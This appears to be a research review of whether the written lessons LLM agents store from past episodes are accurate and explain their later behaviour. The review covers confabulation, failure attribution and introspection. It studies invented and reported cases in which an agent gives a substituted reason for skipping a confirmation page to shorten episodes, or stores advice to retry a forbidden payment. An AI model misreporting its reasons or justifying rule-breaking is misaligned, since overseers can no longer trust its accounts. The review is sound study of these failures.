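# Do the lessons AI agents write about their own experience explain what they do?

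## What lessons agents write, and what would make them unfaithful

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The model receives a task and a description of the current situation as text, writes an action such as a click, a search or a command, and gets the result back as more text. An episode is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of each action and its result. When an episode ends, many agents write a few sentences about, for example, what went wrong and what to try next time. The software around the model stores those sentences and adds some of them to the model's input when a later task begins.

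A lesson here is any statement that an agent draws from past episodes and keeps for later use. It may be a comment on one failure, a general rule or a written skill. Because lessons are in ordinary language, readers may take them as the agent's own explanation of what it learned and why it now behaves as it does. How far to trust that reading depends on how the lessons are produced and on whether and how the model later uses them.

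### Learning with fixed weights

What a language model writes depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the text it receives. Developers could change the weights by training an agent on its own mistakes, but the agents discussed here learn through the prompt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, class this as feedback that works while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged. Unless the feedback is stored, its effect ends with the episode.

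The stored text carries the effect forward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, express the arrangement in one line:

y = π_θ([x; M_raw(x); M_cond(x)])

Here x is the new task, θ is the model's weights, π_θ is the model, and y is its output. M is everything the agent has stored in memory, and M(x) is the part that the software retrieves for task x. The retrieved part can hold raw experience (whole trajectories), condensed experience (lessons distilled from trajectories), or both. Since θ doesn't change between episodes, an earlier episode can affect a later one only through the retrieved text or through something the agent left in its surroundings, such as an edited file.

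### The Reflexion loop

The pattern goes back to *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues. Their agent retries a task it has failed, and each time its prompt includes a written comment on the failure. The loop has five steps.

1. The agent acts. A language model works through the task and produces a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory. The score is often binary feedback, a signal of success or failure and nothing more. On question answering, the answer either matched the reference exactly or did not. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one version of the evaluator was a simple rule: it stopped the agent after more than three rounds of the same action with the same response, or after more than 30 actions.
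3. A language model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier comments, and writes a reflection, a short text about this one episode that usually covers what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The software adds the reflection to the memory store.
5. The environment resets, and the agent tries the same task again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, write the fourth step as

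M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {r(t)}

where M(t) is the store at attempt t and r(t) is the reflection on that attempt. For the fifth step, the model draws its next action from

a ~ π_θ( · | x, h, R(M(t+1), x))

where h is whatever has happened so far in the new attempt and R is the rule that picks text from the store. In Reflexion, R is very simple. Shinn and colleagues kept only the latest one to three reflections, because the models of the time could not take long prompts, so the store in practice forgot its oldest entries.

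The method worked well for its day. With it, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 80% to 91%. Models and memory systems have advanced a lot since then, but most later designs keep the third step, in which the model writes a reflection. The reflection has to diagnose the failure even when the evaluator supplies only a single bit, so the extra content must come either from the trajectory or from the model's general expectations about why such tasks fail. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a failure, which is an old problem in machine learning called credit assignment. They also listed reliance on the model's ability to evaluate itself among the method's disadvantages.

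The model writes the reflection in a separate call from those that chose the actions, and only text passes between the calls. It therefore works from the log, much as an outsider would. Because the model is prompted to explain the failure, it produces an explanation whether or not the log contains enough to support one.

Shinn and colleagues print in full an example in which an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both objects on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and got the reply "Nothing happens." It moved on to desk 2, which had no lamp, tried twice to use the lamp, and failed the task. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, restated its old plan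 of mug first and lamp second, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

So the order of the search probably didn't cause the failure, and the agent didn't adopt the new order anyway. The remark about where the lamp stood fits both the failure and the success much better. Yet Shinn and colleagues accept the agent's diagnosis in their caption, where they present the log as a case of an agent recognizing that it should have looked for the lamp first.

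### Lessons that travel between tasks

A reflection in the original loop serves further attempts at one task. Later systems write lessons for tasks the agent has not seen yet.

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) first let an agent practise on training tasks with Reflexion. They then showed a language model pairs of trajectories from the same task, one failed and one successful, and batches of successes from different tasks. The model maintained a list of general rules, and could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed when the count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent gets the whole list and the successful trajectories from the most similar past tasks. To keep the rules general, the prompt forbids any mention of the trials behind them, so a reader cannot tell from a rule which episodes it came from.

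In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a generator answers each problem using a single document, and a curator then revises that document based on the problem and the answer. The curator has no answer key, so it must judge whether the solution was right. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 93% after the model stored a short Python program that tries the combinations. A variant that also retrieves similar past problems reached 99%. But Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule of thumb, once in the document, can be "equally amplified."

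*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons as separate items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. A language model judges whether each episode succeeded, again without an answer key. The items record strategies from successful episodes and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, the software finds the items from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the system instruction, the standing part of the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 40.5% to 48.8%.

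In Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, a model decides both how the episode went and what to learn from it. If the first judgement is wrong, the agent may store a careful lesson about a failure that never happened. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that in any such design, the agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written down shapes its next decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

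Commercial products now offer memory options close to the research designs. One is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the AWS documentation page *Episodic memory strategy*, the service detects when an episode is complete and writes a structured record of it, with fields for the situation, intent, assessment, justification and reflection. In the background, it compares episodes and writes broader reflections on successful strategies, common failure modes and lessons learned. An agent can search both the records and the broader reflections when it starts a new task.

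Some agent memory is different. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes mainly on the user's corrections and preferences and on facts about the project, and leaves out debugging fixes, among other things. Such a note records what a person told the agent and makes no diagnosis, so there is less in it to get wrong.

### Why people expect readable memory to be transparent

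A memory store is a set of sentences that people can read, whereas fine-tuning stores the effect of an episode in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Shinn and colleagues hoped that verbal learning would make agents "more interpretable and diagnosable," and suggested that people could monitor reflections to check an agent's intent before it used a tool. In *ExpeL*, Zhao and colleagues claim "inherent interpretability" for their rules because users can inspect them, change them and remove harmful ones. Product makers advertise the same advantage. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promises developers that they can trace what an agent learned and where it came from, with a log that links every memory to the agent and session that wrote it.

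When an agent's weights are fixed, the text it retrieves is all that it carries over, and an operator who deletes an entry can be sure that the agent will not read it again. Fine-tuning gives operators no equally reliable way to remove a lesson.

A log of origins can show that a certain session produced the sentence "the search failed because the filter was too narrow," but not that the filter was too narrow or that the agent will choose a wider one tomorrow. This matters because people act on these texts. AWS advises developers to look through reflections and unsuccessful episodes and consider whether changes to the agent's code would fix the problems. If the diagnosis in a reflection is wrong, a developer who relies on it will fix the wrong thing.

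### Three questions to ask of a lesson

Researchers use "faithful" for more than one property of memory. Du uses it to mean that recalled information is accurate and current. Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it to mean how much an agent's behaviour causally depends on the experience in its prompt. A memory can have either property without the other. It helps to replace the word, for now, with three separate questions.

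A lesson is accurate about events if the events it reports happened. Anyone can check this against the trajectory, if it still exists. Some lessons, such as the rule "use broad search terms", report no events, and rules of the *ExpeL* kind take this form by design. Checking such a rule means going back to the episode that prompted it, which is possible only if a record linking the two survives.

A lesson is accurate about causes if the cause it names produced the outcome or led the agent to act as it did. A trajectory seldom settles this, because it records the order of events and not what would have happened otherwise. The direct test is an intervention, which means repeating the episode without the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

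A lesson influences later behaviour if the agent would act differently were the lesson's content different. Testing this means comparing π_θ( · | x, m) with π_θ( · | x, m′), where m is the prompt text with the real lesson and m′ is the same text with the lesson altered. Because models choose actions partly at random, repeated runs are needed to tell a real difference from noise. Zhao and colleagues measured something close to this in 2026 and found that agents often behave much the same after someone corrupts or replaces their condensed lessons.

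The answers can differ, as in this invented example. An agent has to book a meeting room for 14 May through a web form. It enters the date, then spends eleven minutes in another system looking for a cost code. It returns, fills in the code and submits the form. The site ends every session after ten minutes, so the booking does not go through. The agent is told only that the task failed. It writes: "The form did not go through. Always double-check the date."

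The first sentence is true, but the second implies the wrong cause. The date was correct, and the session had expired. We don't yet know whether the lesson affects what the agent does. The table compares this lesson with two others the agent might have written and gives one possible sequel for each. All three lessons and their sequels are invented.

| Lesson in the store | Events | Cause | What the agent does at the next booking |
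|---|---|---|---|
| "The form did not go through. Always double-check the date." | Accurate | Wrong | Rereads the date twice before it submits, which it did not do before |
| "I entered 12 May and the session expired. Collect the details before opening the form." | Wrong: the date was 14 May | Right | Collects the details first |
| "The session expired before I submitted. Collect the details before opening the form." | Accurate | Right | Opens the form first, just as before |

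An auditor who only compared lessons with trajectories would accept the first lesson and reject the second, even though the second is the one that helps. The third lesson is entirely true but doesn't explain how the agent now behaves, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent's behavior to change.

A later success can also make a mistaken lesson look correct. Suppose the agent tries the booking again with the lesson about dates in its prompt. It finds the cost code quickly this time, submits within ten minutes and succeeds. In a system with votes, the lesson might well gain one. But rereading the date didn't help the booking succeed, and it used up part of the ten minutes. Someone could expose the mistake by submitting the original date in a fresh session, where it would go through. To find out whether the lesson is why the agent rereads the date, they would have to remove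 the lesson from the prompt and run the booking several more times.

### Confabulation and rationalization

One way a lesson can come to name the wrong cause is confabulation, which is a confident false account produced without any aim to deceive. The word comes from the study of human memory, and Dixit and colleagues take from that literature the idea of a failure to tell information the mind has generated from information it has observed. They apply the term to agents that write a false account of a task into memory and keep acting on it, as they found in old Reflexion logs. They separate this from hallucination, the usual word for a false statement by a language model, because a hallucination is typically an error in a single output, while a confabulated memory returns in later prompts and can shape later reflections. They measure confabulation with a much narrower test, which counts a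 reflection as confabulated if it fails to mention the object the task is about.

A rationalization replaces the real reason for an action with a plausible or acceptable one. Each statement in it may be true on its own, because the error is in linking that reason to the action.

On the simplest reading, the booking agent's lesson about dates is a confabulation. The feedback contained no cause, but the model was prompted to give one, and it supplied a common reason why forms fail. In another version of this invented story, the agent skips the site's confirmation page because its instructions reward short episodes, then writes, "I skipped the confirmation page because the form had already validated the date." The form had validated the date, so a reader with the full trajectory would find nothing false in the record of events. But the stated reason is not why the agent skipped the page, since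 it would have done so even if the form had not validated the date.

Confabulation and rationalization can overlap, since a model may substitute another reason for the real one without aiming to deceive. Neither label requires a view about what, if anything, the model intends. They need different checks, though. Reading the full trajectory will reveal many confabulations, especially those that misstate the task or the events, but it will not reveal the booking agent's rationalization. To find that, an investigator has to suspect the real reason, remove the reward for short episodes, and see whether the agent starts to open the confirmation page.

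## Wrong diagnoses when feedback says little

The booking agent learned only that its task had failed, and it blamed the date. Other causes fit the same feedback: an expired session, an invalid cost code, a room that someone else had already taken. Bayes' rule shows how little the feedback helps the agent choose among them. If c is a candidate cause and τ the trajectory, then

P(c | τ, failure) ∝ P(failure | c, τ) × P(c | τ)

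Any of these causes would have made the booking fail, so the first factor on the right is about 1 for each and can't distinguish between them. Only the second factor can, and it depends on what the log shows and the model's prior expectations about web forms. If the log contains no trace of the real cause, those expectations determine the diagnosis.

According to *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a success-or-failure signal does not show which assumption was mistaken, which decision mattered or when a correction should apply. The trajectory may not show these things either. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a successful run may include needless detours and a failed run may include good moves, so a lesson from a single run can include details irrelevant to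 the result. In their training method, the model compares its reflections on successful and failed attempts at the same task, which a Reflexion agent that keeps failing cannot do because it has no successful attempt.

A reflection can still be useful without always being right. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares ruling out a single attempt with ruling out every attempt that begins the same way. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has about 9.8 million possible sequences. Learning that one complete sequence fails eliminates only that sequence, while learning that the second step was already wrong eliminates all 390,625 sequences that start with the same two steps. The theory therefore assumes that a model that has seen the same failure several times can find the earliest wrong step with reasonable probability. A model that examines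 only the later steps may keep restarting from a beginning that cannot work.

Stored reflections can create a similar loop, because a wrong first diagnosis can influence both the second attempt and the account of it.

### Reflections that stop changing

Dixit and colleagues looked for this loop in public Reflexion logs, in which gpt-3.5-turbo had up to 15 trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. On 50 of the tasks the agent failed at least once and wrote at least one reflection. A memory confabulation, in their sense, survives even though the environment states the correct task again at every reset. In symbols, their test for a confabulated reflection r(t) on a task x is

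obj(x) ∉ r(t)

where obj(x) is the object that the task is about. A second measure, the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), shows how far an agent's reflections repeat one another. For a memory M that holds the reflections r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on,

RRR = |{ r_i : i ≥ 1 and sim(r_i, r_j) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i }| / (|M| − 1)

Here, sim is a standard score for how closely two strings of characters match. If an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four are near copies of earlier ones, the RRR is 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a task "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or higher.

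Sixteen of the 50 tasks were frozen. The agent took an average of 7.6 trials to succeed on these, compared with 1.5 on the other 34. Across all 50 tasks, the rank correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.808. None of the 121 reflections on the frozen tasks named the correct object. In the most striking case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. On some other frozen tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

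Dixit and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The other objections below were added for this report, based on the paper's tables and prompts.

Part of the correlation follows from how RRR works. An agent cannot repeat itself until its second reflection. If the other 34 tasks took 1.5 trials on average, many of them can have produced only one reflection, so they could not be frozen. In a longer run, each new reflection also has more earlier ones to match.

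RRR also measures repetition rather than error. An agent may score 1 if it correctly diagnoses a problem it can't fix and writes the same sentence ten times, or 0 if it keeps rewording a false diagnosis.

Naming the object is a crude proxy for a correct diagnosis. The Reflexion agent that blamed the order of its search for the mug and the lamp named both objects, so its reflection would pass the test. The reflection "pick it up before trying to heat it" would fail because it doesn't name the object, even if it were exactly right. Dixit and colleagues concede the first problem, that a reflection can name the object and still misdiagnose the failure.

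Dixit and colleagues took the target object from the name of each task's game directory and searched for it in the stored reflections. They found it in none of the 121 cases, which is suspicious because even a weak model might be expected to lose track of its task only some of the time. If the directories were paired with the wrong logs, the reflections would describe other tasks sensibly but never name the expected object. A mismatch would also explain how agents that wrote only about the wrong object went on to solve most of these tasks, as the trial counts suggest. The cases where the reflection names the right destination are some evidence against a mismatch, though ALFWorld reuses a small set of destinations. Nobody appears to have checked for a mismatch, which would be easy to do by comparing the task statement inside each log with the directory name.

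### Does more detailed feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false reflections to a lack of detail in the feedback. A unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code, shows which assertion failed, so the model has something specific to explain. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs to test this explanation.

| Tasks | Feedback | Frozen | Average RRR as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
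| ALFWorld (household chores) | Success or failure | 16 of 50 (32%) | 0.64 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Success or failure | 55 of 67 (82%) | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.059 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0.59 |

The HotpotQA row doesn't belong in this comparison. If 46 of 100 questions had an RRR of at least 0.5, the average over all 100 would be at least 0.23, but the row gives 0.059. In the paper's text, 5.9% is how often the agent corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next, and the 46 are questions it never got right in seven trials. So the 0.059 appears to be a correction rate, and "frozen" here means unsolved. The text then compares the 5.9% with "64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop" as if all three were correction rates, but those two are repetition rates, for which a higher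 number is worse.

That leaves three sets of tasks. The gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval could easily be chance, since the samples were 50 and 23. The gap between WebShop and HumanEval is too large to be chance, but shopping and programming differ in much more than their feedback. The WebShop reflections do fit the hypothesis in one respect. On the frozen tasks, 56% of them described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, but not which size, colour or price limit the agent had missed.

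The hypothesis is plausible, and the argument from Bayes' rule supports it, because a message helps to distinguish between causes when some would produce it and others would not. A convincing test would vary how detailed the feedback is while keeping the tasks the same.

### Reruns without memory and with failures taken from the log

Dixit and colleagues recognized that frozen tasks might simply be harder. They reran all 16 with gpt-3.5-turbo, wiping its memory before every trial and allowing ten trials. The agent solved two tasks, both involving examining an object under a lamp. Each took one trial by the paper's count, compared with seven and eight in the original logs, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that the stored reflections had done harm. The agent failed the other 14 in every trial, which they attribute to a capability gap unrelated to memory.

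The paper's table makes this second conclusion doubtful. It lists how many trials each frozen task took in the original logs, when the agent was using its supposedly false reflections. The number is nine or lower for 12 of the 16 tasks. The 16 numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. The totals should match if each failed trial produced one reflection and the run then ended in success. Yet the table also reports that 0 of 16 tasks were solved, and the text states that none was solved within ten trials.

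If the individual counts are right, the agent failed ten tasks without memory but solved them with false reflections in its prompt. The reflections may have helped despite being wrong, for instance by pushing the agent to try something new. It's also possible that the model or set-up changed between the original runs and the reruns, or that the counts don't mean what the caption says. In any of these cases, 14 failures without memory don't show that the tasks were beyond the model. The evidence of harm is also thin, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from two tasks.

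They tried two remedies. In the first, they asked the model to quote the failed step, give its cause and then write a new plan. With this change, the agent solved the same two tasks as the agent without memory. In the second, a short program found the failures instead of the model. It searched each trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for identical actions in a row. It added these to the reflection prompt, with instructions to explain each one and not to invent its own interpretation.

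With this log-based extraction, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the target object, up from none, and average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than before. The additional task involved a mug and a desk lamp, and the agent had spent its first trials following a route from a different room layout. Once the prompt listed the failed action, the agent looked for another lamp and found one.

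The rise to 86% is weaker evidence than it looks because the new prompt also restates the task on a separate line, above the list of failures, and tells the model to name exact objects. The prompt therefore supplies the word that the measure checks for, and that line could explain some or all of the rise.

The program also records symptoms, which may not be the causes of the failure. In the original Reflexion example with the mug and the lamp, the agent got "Nothing happens" when it tried to go to the desk where it already was. The program would have listed this as a failure, though it was harmless. It would also have listed the attempts to use the lamp at the wrong desk, but the agent would still have had to work out that the lamp was somewhere else.

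Dixit and colleagues then tried extraction on the four frozen HumanEval problems, using the failed assertion and the type of error. Average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44 with the new prompt, but only because the agent solved two of the problems at the first attempt, so it wrote no reflections on them and they counted as zero. On the other two, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. All 18 reflections mentioned the error type, but the agent solved neither problem, though it had solved one of them before.

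The most informative rerun used ordinary Reflexion, with no remedy, and a different model, gpt-4o-mini. The model named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections on the 16 ALFWorld tasks, but it solved only two tasks, as many as gpt-3.5-turbo had solved without memory. Its average RRR was 0.53, so it mostly repeated itself. It also made new kinds of mistakes. On one task, numbered planning notes from its reflections ended up in its actions, and the environment rejected every one.

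Dixit and colleagues conclude that confabulation and task ability are separate problems. The result fits that conclusion, but it also shows that their test captures little, because a model can pass it every time without identifying why it keeps failing at the task.

These models are old, but reflections still help newer ones on the ALFWorld benchmark. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) ran Reflexion with three newer open-weight models on 134 ALFWorld tasks that the agents had not practised on. The models succeeded on 46.7%, 87.3% and 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 29.3%, 70.4% and 72.7% for an agent with no memory. The strongest of the three has little room left to improve on this benchmark. Success rates don't show whether the diagnoses were right, so researchers have had to study diagnosis separately.

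### How well models find the decisive step

The search for the step that made an agent fail is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for it, Who&When, from 184 failures of systems in which several agents take turns. They call a mistake by agent i at step t decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

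Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

Z is 1 for a failed trajectory and 0 for a successful one, and τ^(i,t) is the trajectory with that one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts. The definition depends on whether correcting a mistake would change the outcome, but the three experts who labelled the data judged this by studying the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. They marked between 15% and 30% of their first judgements as uncertain, whereas the reflections in a Reflexion memory have no such marking.

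The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases. Recent models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models and reported these step accuracies:

| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
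| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

A random guess would be right about 11% of the time on a nine-step log and 3% on a 29-step log. The models do far better than that, but on long logs they still pick a different step from the experts more than half the time. The ranking of the models means little because, judging by the percentages, the test set had only 28 long logs, so each log is worth 3.6 points. The task is also easier than writing a good reflection in one respect, because the model only has to identify a step, not explain what was wrong with it.

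One reason for the errors is that the damage is often easier to see than the mistake that caused it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In their example from Who&When, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends its later steps trying to recover. A method that judges each step separately will tend to pick one of those later steps as the mistake. A program that collects error messages has the same weakness.

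Their remedy passes some of the suspicion backwards. A language model reads the trajectory, and a statistic computed from its internal activations gives each step s_i a score S(s_i) for how likely it is to be an error. The final score is

S̃(s_i) = S(s_i) + γB_i

where B_i is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention ties each of them to step i, and γ sets how much this counts. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found the decisive step in 48% of the shorter Who&When logs and 34% of the longer ones. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues simply showed the same model the whole log and asked, it managed 17% and 11%.

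A model's activations can hold information that its written diagnosis leaves out. Zheng and colleagues also found this in seven small open-weight models, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the decisive step in 48% of short logs, while the best of three prompts identified it in 14%. They describe this as a model that "knows but won't say." That may be too strong, since the probe was trained on logs with the decisive step labelled and the prompted model had no such help. Still, a wrong written diagnosis doesn't prove that the model lacked the information for a better one.

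*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) concludes that models can identify the steps that contribute to a failure, and that benchmarks with one right answer had hidden this. Three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The researchers ranked the steps by number of votes and compared this ranking with one from repeated runs of a model, and the models did far better than chance.

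This criticism of the scores is fair, so the table above probably understates how well the models did. But it doesn't make a stored lesson more trustworthy. If three experts with the full log choose different steps, an agent that names only one cause is claiming more than the log supports. Even when an agent agrees with the experts, only a rerun with the step corrected could prove that the step caused the failure.

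Two newer methods make a diagnosis easier to check. AgentRx, which the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes, asks a model for rules that a correct run should obey, then tests each step against them and gives the results to a judge model. In *My FAULT* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues require the model to give an error type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step for every error it reports, and their software checks the quotation against the log. A matching quotation shows that the event happened. To estimate how much each type of error matters, the researchers compare how often it occurs in successful and failed runs of the same task. This comparison still gives only a correlation, but it draws on many runs, whereas a reflection draws on one. The researchers use the results to train the model's weights, but the same checks could screen lessons before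 an agent stores them.

Modest accuracy may be enough for an agent that keeps revising its diagnosis. If it picks the right step a third of the time and drops guesses that don't work, it will probably find it within a few attempts. But an agent that stores its first guess and stops looking will probably keep a wrong diagnosis.

### When the agent also judges its own success

In the cases so far, the agent knew that it had failed. When a model has to judge whether the agent failed, as in ReasoningBank and Dynamic Cheatsheet, an error can become recommended practice. The first version of a June 2026 paper, *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*, named this problem. The same agent does the task, summarizes it and decides what to remember, so a run that is wrong but self-consistent can enter memory as a success.

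The revised version, *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), narrows the definition to cases where the agent made an error during the task and the stored lesson recommends or justifies that error. In its example, the rules forbid customers from paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent then decides that it did things in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder the steps and try the forbidden payment again.

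Three annotators checked lessons from simulated retail customer service tasks where at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. When a single agent wrote lessons from its own run, 22% of them gave a wrong diagnosis. The figure was 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for a variant that compares four runs of each task. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the uncertainty around these figures is unknown.

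The rates also leave out many wrong diagnoses. The booking agent had entered the date correctly, so its advice to double-check the date endorses no error and would not count. A lesson that credits a real success to the wrong step would probably not count either.

To reduce the problem, Zhu and colleagues use three different models. Two of them each attempt the task twice, and the third compares the four runs and proposes lessons. A lesson is kept only if the first two models both vote for it. This lowered the trap rate to 5%. In a separate test on a fixed pool of proposed lessons, of which 80% were correct, the double vote rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and 18% of the correct ones. The reviewers only read the existing runs and never try a lesson out, so both can approve a lesson based on a misconception they share.

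Zhu and colleagues also measured the harm done by false lessons. They chose new retail tasks for which the software had retrieved a lesson that annotators had judged false, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the false lesson in the prompt, 30% without it, and 20% with a corrected version. Task success was 40%, 55% and 65% respectively. The false lesson evidently did harm, but the agent often made the same error without it. The model's own tendencies may have produced both the original error and the lesson that justified it.

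Removing a false lesson may not remove all of its effects. Wang and colleagues describe error reproduction, in which a false rule shapes the agent's actions, the software stores the resulting trajectory, and a model later derives the same false rule from it. This can happen even after the first rule is deleted, because the trajectory is still stored.

Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep the trajectories, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In four comparisons, agents that discarded their guidance did better than agents that stored it for reuse. The gap was largest for the weakest model, which succeeded on 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For a stronger model the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues did not check in these comparisons whether the stored guidance was false, and some of it may have been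 true but unsuited to the new task. They also found that rules associated with poor results tended to have "parents" that were too, though they describe this only as an association. Bad guidance can still affect later tasks under their design, because the trajectories it shaped stay in the store after the guidance is discarded.

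## Lessons that give a reason other than the real one

The booking agent that blamed the date lacked information about the real cause, an expired session. An error message about the session would probably have led to a better lesson. The agent that skipped the confirmation page to keep its episode short had that reason in its prompt but gave a different one in its lesson. No message from the website could correct that lesson, because nothing on the website shows why the agent skipped the page.

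An investigator who could switch both conditions on and off would recognize a substituted reason by this pattern:

P(a | r, s) ≈ P(a | r, not s), while P(a | not r, s) is much lower

Here a is the action (skipping the page), r is the real reason (the reward for short episodes) and s is the stated reason (the validated date). Removing r makes the agent skip the page much less often, while removing s has almost no effect.

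Very few researchers have run a similar test on stored lessons. Most of the evidence is indirect, and the first question is how much access a model can have to its own reasons.

### What a model can know about its own reasons

A language model produces each action through its activations, the numbers it computes from the prompt and its weights. The log keeps the action and any reasoning the model wrote out, but not the activations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model produces explanations of itself by the same process as the rest of its output, with no access to information about that process. If so, the booking agent explains the skipped page much as any reader of the log would, by choosing a reason that a sensible agent might have had. People do this too. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett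 and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Researchers can test whether a model has only an outsider's view of itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with privileged access to its own state should report that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. In the test, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, and other models judged the temperature from the same sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), experiments of this kind show that a model's report follows the style of the text and not the actual setting, so anyone reading the text could make the same guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tasks it studies, a simple classifier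 that sees only the model's input does as well as the model.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked models to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given scenario. Every model did only slightly better than chance. The booking agent would have to make a similar distinction, since the reward and the validated date could both explain why it skipped the page.

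Other experiments suggest that models can partly report what drives their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes one in which researchers trained models to make choices by giving random weights to the attributes of each option. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, and they couldn't use common sense to infer the weights because these were random. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights. The models may also have learned their preferences as a fact during training, which they could recall without observing any decision.

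*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether ordinary explanations help other models predict how a model will behave. Explanations the model had written about itself helped more than explanations by models from other families. This was true even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, so the advantage can't come only from a model's access to its own reasoning text.

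Training can improve self-reports further. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to describe their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those same computations, even when the other models were more capable. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning could produce reports that did not depend on the internal signal they were meant to describe. The researchers corrected this, in a narrow task, by changing the signal during training.

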